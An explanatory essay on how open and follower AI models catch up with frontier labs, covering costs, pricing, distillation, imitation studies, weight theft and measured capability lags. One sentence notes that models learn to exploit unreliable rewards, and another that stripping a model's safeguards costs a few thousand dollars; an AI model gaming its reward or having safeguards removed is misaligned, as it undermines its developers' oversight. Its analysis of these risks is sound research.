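In practice, leaders have increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues compare the $4.6 million for GPT-3 with a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader in the example doubles its budget every year and the smaller company doesn't, after three years the leader will be spending 80 times as much as the smaller company, and the delay will have grown from 2.1 years to 4.0.

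Leaders can also keep better algorithms secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. A follower that doesn't learn of an improvement can't use it to cut its costs. Pilz and colleagues say in a footnote that AI capable of research could widen this advantage, which is the feedback behind the forecast of a single winner.

Performance ceilings help followers catch up with the leader. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending on that task improves accuracy very little. An AI model that filters harmful phrases from messages may soon be as good as it needs to be. But ceilings don't protect followers where the best system takes most of the reward. In financial trading, a tiny speed advantage can be worth a great deal, and a slightly better argument may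 be enough to win a lawsuit.

### How fast do costs really fall?

Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate for algorithms alone, and Cunningham and colleagues use it in their model of self-improving AI, but the uncertainty is wide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, the delay would be 3.9 years at the slow end and 1.4 years at the fast end. Better chips shorten the delay further, since the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, according to a finding cited by Pilz and colleagues.

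Small developers may also benefit less than these averages imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain comes from methods that help mainly in very large training runs. They concluded that algorithms for small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed. If so, the access effect takes longer to reach hobbyists than the table implies.

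Whichever estimate is right, falling costs alone can't explain how closely today's followers trail the leaders. If costs fall threefold a year, a developer that receives every new algorithm immediately would still need about 70% of the leader's budget to stay only four months behind. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and many of their developers spend much less than that. These developers must be getting something else from the leaders, such as published ideas or model outputs, or using their money better.

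### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost. Copying the trained model's weights costs almost nothing, though every answer still uses some computing power. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run for each million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to charge $11 per million to break even. If it sells 1,000 trillion, it can charge $2. The company with the most customers can therefore undercut the rest, which makes it hard for many companies to pay for frontier training at the same time.

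In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra similarly found fierce competition among leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They worried that one company might come to dominate, and that companies might control both model development and the chips, data or products connected to it.

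Open weights let companies compete to run the same model. Any company with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model without paying the original $1 billion, so in the example it can charge little more than $1. The economist Mert Demirer counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving open models. More than 20 offered some of the same models, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can switch to another without changing models.

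Prices have fallen a lot, but estimates of how much vary widely depending on which models and prices are compared. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Demirer estimates a fall of about 1,000-fold for models that led the field in 2023.

Somebody still has to pay for training the open models. Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family, and Amazon has released its first open-weight model. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*, Amazon's model costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails. The analyst Wei Sun explained that open models may bring customers to a company's cloud services and hardware, but was unsure whether they would earn lasting revenue, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, a summary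 of a CNBC report from December 2026.

A laboratory without such a business has to earn more from the model itself. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to 2.3 to 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla counts as the first list-price rise for an open model. But by October, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, were cutting prices, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

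The prices of closed models can also be misleadingly low. *Winning the AI race, losing the AI market* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2026) cites an estimate that a $200 monthly subscription could buy about $8,000 worth of Anthropic's coding service or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's. Investors cover part of the difference. If they stop, closed models will become more expensive and cheap models more attractive.

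### Who is using the cheap models?

The most detailed public data comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reported that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025. Over two weeks in late November and early December 2026, models from Chinese laboratories accounted for 75% of tokens and those from American laboratories for 17%, according to a tracker that UA.News cites.

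Chinese laboratories were clearly ahead, but 75% is the high estimate of their share. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 53% of tokens in the week to 22 November, or 111 trillion of 210 trillion. The counts probably differ partly because they include different models. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives a Chinese total of 86.7 trillion tokens for one week in October, but the five largest Chinese models account for about 82 trillion of that, so the total seems to leave out most lower-ranked models.

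They were not earning a matching share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That was before most of the Chinese growth, and "closed" is not the same as "American", so the figures can't be combined into one account of the market. But price differences can easily explain such a split. ASPI lists prices of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek's low-cost tier. If 75 million input tokens go to DeepSeek and 17 million to Fable 5, DeepSeek earns $10.50 and Anthropic earns $170, or 94% of the total. The real market has many prices between those, so this example exaggerates the split.

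OpenRouter's paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while spending rose 7.6-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by 83%. Some of the fall came from price cuts and some from customers moving to cheaper models.

Spending then stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison while spending stayed flat. Its measure of price elasticity, the percentage growth in use for each 1% fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1, lower prices increase use just enough to keep spending level, which benefits users but makes it harder for companies to recover the cost of training.

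Cheap models also seem to take most of their customers from one another. Lisk (2026) estimated demand on OpenRouter over 27 weeks and found that users switch about 15 times more readily between two open models, or between two closed ones, than from one kind to the other. By these estimates, if the price of one open model fell by 10%, use of another open model would fall by about 1.3%, and use of a closed model by less than 0.1%. Tunguz (2025), an investor's analysis of the 2025 data, describes a similar split, in which closed providers can keep their prices high for critical work while open models attract cost-sensitive users. DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from nearly 80% to 40% that year as other Chinese companies gained share.

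Some customers do switch to cheaper models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive says the change saves millions.

### Why one platform is not the market

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare prices and switch easily. The market data company YipitData says these customers are likely to be price-sensitive and often look for the most tokens per dollar. It found that average token prices fell 44% on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025, but only about 20% at the large cloud companies, where many big businesses buy AI.

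OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the world's AI use, so a share of its traffic is not a share of the total. Cloutier and colleagues reported 40 trillion tokens a day for Fireworks in August. At that rate, Fireworks alone would handle 280 trillion a week, compared with 210 trillion a week for all of OpenRouter in late November.

Consumer data shows American companies ahead. UA.News cites research by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models had more than 90% of the traffic on American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include people who use ChatGPT directly, whom OpenRouter doesn't count. OpenRouter counts tokens, so a program that sends a million requests to DeepSeek overnight adds a lot to its total, even if the developer never visits an AI website.

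In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. An ordinary developer might use a closed model for difficult work and a cheap open one for routine work, so both kinds of company could count that developer as a customer.

### "We have no moat"

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Two months earlier, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked, and hobbyists had quickly started improving it. The researcher wrote that hobbyists were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights. He warned that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about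 as good, and he wanted Google to work with the open-source community.

He was right that a lead in technology would not last. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Llama 2, which Meta released that summer, was the first open model to approach the frontier. They say that frontier laboratories have since jumped ahead at the start of each new era and other developers have worked out how to follow. But in the memo he underestimated how much still depended on companies willing to spend the first few million or billion dollars. The hobbyists of 2023 had not paid to train LLaMA, and NovaSky had not paid to train the models behind Sky-T1.

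The memo's prediction about customers has been less accurate so far. Closed providers took nearly all of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025, more than two years after the memo, and by August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion. A company can evidently make a lot of money from a lead of a few months if it keeps renewing that lead.

Still, the memo's warning applied only if free models were about as good, and for most of this period they weren't. DeepSeek's R1 attracted huge attention in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic rich. If many larger customers follow Lindy, the memo's prediction will come true a few years late.

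## How is a cheap copy made, and what does it fail to copy?

If followers had to rely on falling costs alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind. Many are only months behind because they also benefit from the leader's work. They can use its published ideas, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or copy its models' weights. Each method saves the follower some work, but none copies everything the leader has.

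### Published ideas and the people who know them

A follower that takes only ideas reads the papers, works out whatever they omit and trains its own model. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a well-known example. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that long chains of reasoning make a model much better at mathematics, but had not published its method.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes a method that doesn't require another model's reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and training it to do more of whatever earns a reward. The model attempts each problem 16 times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its "advantage":

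advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a good base model, meaning one that can already solve hard problems occasionally after its first training on a huge amount of text.

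DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model, V3, using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 5.3 million attempts at training problems. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several more stages of training to produce R1.

Even V3 probably learned something from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on recent web pages copies the leading models a little, even unintentionally.

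Good ideas can save a lot of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. DeepSeek has published the methods behind this 11-fold saving, so the next follower can use them too, but it will still need chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

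Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments. A follower can learn about those by hiring someone who worked on the leader's model. This could save most of the cost of research, if the estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments is typical. People do change jobs, and the R1 paper's author list marks at least three contributors as having left DeepSeek. But a recruit doesn't bring the weights or the training data, and their knowledge becomes outdated as their former employer moves on. Outsiders can rarely tell how much hiring contributed to a particular model, since neither company has much reason to publish it.

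### How distillation works

Distillation takes more of the original, because the follower learns from what the leader's model does. Its original purpose was harmless. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to turn large, slow models into small ones that a company could afford to offer to many users.

The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A model that sorts photos into categories gives each category a probability. For a photo of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still a much larger one than "carrot". A student model trained on these probabilities can learn that BMWs resemble garbage trucks more than carrots, which the correct label alone would not teach it.

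These small probabilities have little effect on training unless they are made larger. Hinton and his coauthors therefore "soften" them with a number T, the temperature. If the model gives category i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. The student is trained at the same high temperature used for the teacher, then goes back to 1 afterwards.

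| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher at T = 1 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Teacher at T = 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Student at T = 2, partway through training | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Correct label | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The student is trained to reduce a loss, the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's softened probability and q is the student's. The loss is 0.927 in the example and would fall to 0.802 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training changes each raw score in proportion to (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. This raises the student's score for "BMW", lowers its score for "carrot" by the same amount, and leaves "garbage truck" unchanged because the student's probability for it already matches the teacher's. Training on the correct label would have lowered the score for "garbage truck" as well.

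When the correct labels are available, the student can learn from both:

loss = a × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher) + (1 − a) × (cross-entropy with the correct label)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by giving the correct label much less weight than the teacher. Softening shrinks the teacher's effect on training, and the T² compensates for this.

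"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. The large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also learned, as a student, from the teacher's softened probabilities. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. Once its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

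### Copying from text

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, but a rival who uses a closed model through its developer's service usually gets only the text. The rival therefore collects the closed model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to make each token of those answers more likely.

A single text answer gives the student less information than the full set of probabilities. In the example above, the teacher would usually output only "BMW". Finding out that it gives a garbage truck about four times the probability of a carrot would take about 1,000 answers, of which roughly 74 would be "garbage truck" and 19 "carrot". The length of text partly makes up for this, since a long worked solution contains thousands of tokens.

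Copying appeals to followers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it. A Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan collected GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then used them to train a smaller model to do the planning.

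Companies can do the same on a much larger scale. American security agencies allege that six Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since late 2024. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegation, according to the Ukrainian news report *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей* (Finance.ua).

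### Style without the knowledge

In early 2023 several groups claimed that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by making their own imitations. They took models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and trained them on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online.

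Training models to imitate ChatGPT didn't improve their results on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes made them worse. Yet in blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The crowd workers were responding to style. Before Meta's LLaMA was trained to imitate ChatGPT, it wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation answered a technical question with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but everything it said was wrong.

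Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 trivia questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions, then trained the same models on them.

| Training | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those on the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it. A follower can copy a particular skill cheaply, but copying everything the teacher can do would require a huge and very varied set of answers. People can easily overestimate a copy if they test it on the skill its maker chose, because that is where it performs best.

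Gudibande and colleagues explain the result this way: a model gets most of its knowledge from its enormous first round of training, and a small amount of later training teaches it how to use that knowledge. Training it to answer confidently about things it doesn't know may just teach it to guess. They conclude that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data.

### What reasoning traces changed

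That conclusion was too pessimistic about mathematics and programming. After training R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. About 600,000 of these examples were reasoning traces, which include the working as well as the final answer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the resulting models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and programming tasks.

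Training a small model on R1's traces also worked better than putting it through the same reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a weak model rarely solves a hard problem in 16 attempts, so it has few successes to learn from. The traces give it a successful solution to every problem, and the teacher's developer has already paid for the millions of failed attempts made along the way.

DeepSeek's students differed from the 2023 imitations in several ways. Their base models were stronger. Their training examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek also threw out solutions with wrong answers, whereas the 2023 conversations included ChatGPT's mistakes. The published comparisons don't separate these effects, so it is hard to say how much the reasoning itself contributed.

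In other respects the 2023 findings still look right. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were about mathematics or code, the subjects in which its students did well. Sky-T1 was uneven in the same way. More training of this kind didn't give R1 itself more facts either. Between R1-Zero and the finished R1, the score on one programming test rose from 12.2 to 53.3, while that on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, went from 30.3 to 30.1.

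It is less clear how well a student performs on problems unlike any in its training. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, suggest that a student might copy a teacher's answers without copying the internal process that makes them reliable. It could then match the teacher on a benchmark but fail on longer tasks or reworded questions. They propose a way to test this but report no experiments, so for now it is a reasonable guess.

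### Can a student beat its teacher?

A follower who can check the teacher's answers can train the student almost entirely on correct ones, even if the teacher is often wrong. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If the follower asks four times and each attempt is independent, at least one answer will be correct 97% of the time. Training on the correct answers might therefore let the student surpass the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's ability was roughly an upper limit for the student, which seems right if the student only imitates typical answers.

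DeepSeek's intermediate models provide weak evidence that a student model improved on its teacher. The company collected correct solutions from a model called Dev2 and used them, along with other data, to train Dev3. Dev2 scored 74.0% on the AIME and Dev3 scored 78.1%, a difference of only about one problem in 30. Dev3 did slightly worse on another mathematics test, and the other data might also have helped it.

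Reinforcement learning can improve a model further after distillation. Dev1, which learned from only a few thousand worked solutions, scored 59.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning then produced Dev2, which scored 74.0%. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the teacher's ability no longer limits the model. A follower could use distillation to get close to the leader and then keep improving through reinforcement learning.

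This works only where a computer can reliably check the answer. DeepSeek says that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that models learn to exploit unreliable ones. DeepSeek's results also show a model improving on its own earlier versions, which is much easier than overtaking a leader that is also improving. The commenter who replied to Helm-Burger may still be right that copying alone lets a follower catch up but not get ahead.

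### Taking the weights

A follower that downloads an open model's weights immediately gets all of the model's capabilities. It can then change the model for far less than it would cost to build one. Sky-T1's chip-hours in this table come from NovaSky, and the rest come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | What its developer did | Chip-hours |
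|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Trained a model from scratch | about 6,000,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Trained a model from scratch | 2,788,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning stage only | about 258,000 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Adapted a Meta model to Southeast Asian languages | about 76,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | Adapted a small Google model to Southeast Asian languages | 1,350 |
| Sky-T1 | Trained an Alibaba model on another model's solutions | 152 |

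Sky-T1 used about one eighteen-thousandth as many chip-hours as V3.

Someone who changes a model's weights can also change its name. In a report on Chinese models in the American economy, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees also say that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

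The weights don't include the training data or the methods used to produce them, so the follower can adjust the model it has but can't easily build the next one. If the developer stops publishing weights, the follower has to find another source or learn to train its own models. The House committees note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

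Theft gives the follower the same things, except that the stolen model can be a closed one that only its developer has. A thief needs access to the developer's systems, through a break-in or an insider, but doesn't need to spend anything on training. Stolen weights contain all of the model's skills, including abilities the developer never offered to the public, while distillation partially copies only the skills someone thought to ask about. A thief also avoids the problems of a weak base model, because the stolen weights include the base.

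A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the leader still has its researchers, data and record of failed experiments. A thief without enough chips would struggle to keep up, as DeepCent does in the AI 2027 scenario.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3 is the most famous cheap model, mostly because of one number. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which it calculates as follows:

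| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including distillation from an R1 model | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported hours are believable, though some people doubted that the real number could be so low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size and design should need about 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was lower than DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computing.

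The number covers much less than many people thought. It is a rental price for the final training run, so it doesn't include salaries or the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. DeepSeek says it also leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The table has no line for training the R1 model that taught V3 to reason.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it also leaves out the true cost of data that they allege DeepSeek took from American models. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately add synthetic data when training V3's base model, but this doesn't settle the matter because the statement doesn't cover the later training.

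The advisory presents no public evidence that would let outsiders check the claim. Its list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough to be used for V3. But it also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than seven months after V3. GPT-5 might have helped with later updates, but it can't have contributed to the original $5.6 million training run.

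If the allegation is true, the answers may not have cost much. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 would cost about $215,000. Even if DeepSeek bought four answers for each one it kept, the total would be under $900,000. It would have saved more by not having to build the teacher models, which American companies had already paid for. There is no obvious way to decide how much of that cost belongs in V3's budget.

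The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final training run for someone who already had the design, the data and a working system for using 2,048 chips, but not of what it cost to get those things in place.

### Running the copy

A model that was cheap to make can still be expensive to use. Keeping the eight chips used to train Sky-T1 busy answering questions would cost another $450 every 19 hours, or more than $200,000 a year.

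The largest open models need much more hardware. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but they have to be in the memory of AI chips to answer questions at a useful speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for the model lists 64 or more chips. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, 64 would cost about $1.1 million a year. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, give a lower minimum of eight much more powerful Nvidia GB300s, with several groups of machines for a busy service.

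Many large models, including V3, use a design called a mixture of experts, which reduces computation by using only part of the model for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This makes each answer cheaper, but all 671 billion still have to be held in memory because the next token may need different ones. A company with millions of users can spread the cost of that memory over all of them, while someone running the model only for themselves pays for the same memory and leaves most of it idle.

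Reasoning models pose another problem because they write so much. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for its general ones. A student that learns from long solutions will write long solutions too, and its owner pays for every token. DeepSeek admits that R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions.

People who can't afford the hardware for the largest open models can use smaller ones, but these are less capable. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla used in September, the best open model that fit on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fit on a single chip scored 23 below. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but far fewer people can run it, so most people who use the strongest open models will rent them from a company with a data center.

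## How far behind are the copies, and is the gap closing?

During 2026, the best open-weight models were usually about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, and there is no good evidence that it is steadily closing. Outsiders can't reliably tell which models are copies, so nearly all the measurements compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons measure how quickly followers catch up by any means, including their own research.

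### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a follower matching it. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

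Because scores are uncertain, the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, and it gives an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. If the open model has to have the higher score, the average is six months.

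Over the same period, open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is probably a better description of a gap that size than four.

The lag also depends on which day someone measures it, because it keeps growing until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI averages over every day, so its figures include this waiting time. Counting only release days gives a shorter lag for the same models.

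### What the measurements found

In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. When it compared countries, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The seven-month gap for Chinese models is much longer than the three-month gap for open models, partly because the two groups include different models. The American company Meta made some of the leading open models in those years, and its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at release, by Raschka's count.

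The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website, and models get five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

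The other kind is a long attack on a simulated network. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats these attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them.

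In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability.

| Measured by | Period or date | Test | Who is behind whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Open models behind closed | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Open models behind closed | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter rule |
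| Epoch AI | 2023 to the end of 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Chinese models behind American | 7 months on average |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's hacking tests | Open models behind closed | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 behind closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 behind closed models | 6 to 7 months |
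| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon's Ergo behind closed models | 177 days |

Only rows that use the same test to compare the same groups can show a trend. AISI's figure was 4 to 7 months in July and Barry's was 6 to 7 months in October, but these came from different tests, so the difference doesn't mean that open models fell further behind over the summer.

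The best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one (last two rows).

### One model can have several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that 24 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose were about images or about carrying out a task over many steps as an agent. None was about long documents or hacking, and there was little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

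Independent tests also disagree about K3, and about DeepSeek's V4-Pro:

| Model | Test | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
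| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attack | AISI | more than 7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each index combines its tests. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total in July. Epoch AI instead estimates a single ability for each model and two numbers for each test, its difficulty and its slope. In the standard form of this method:

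expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each test also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability, so a test with a steep slope better separates models of similar strength. Epoch AI picks the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. A model that does well on easy coding tests and badly on very hard mathematics gets less credit on this index than on one that includes a lot of coding.

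scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability, which seems about right. Someone choosing a coding assistant should care more about K3's lag of six weeks than its lag of five months. But the longer lag is more relevant to whether a follower could take over work that nobody has turned into a popular test.

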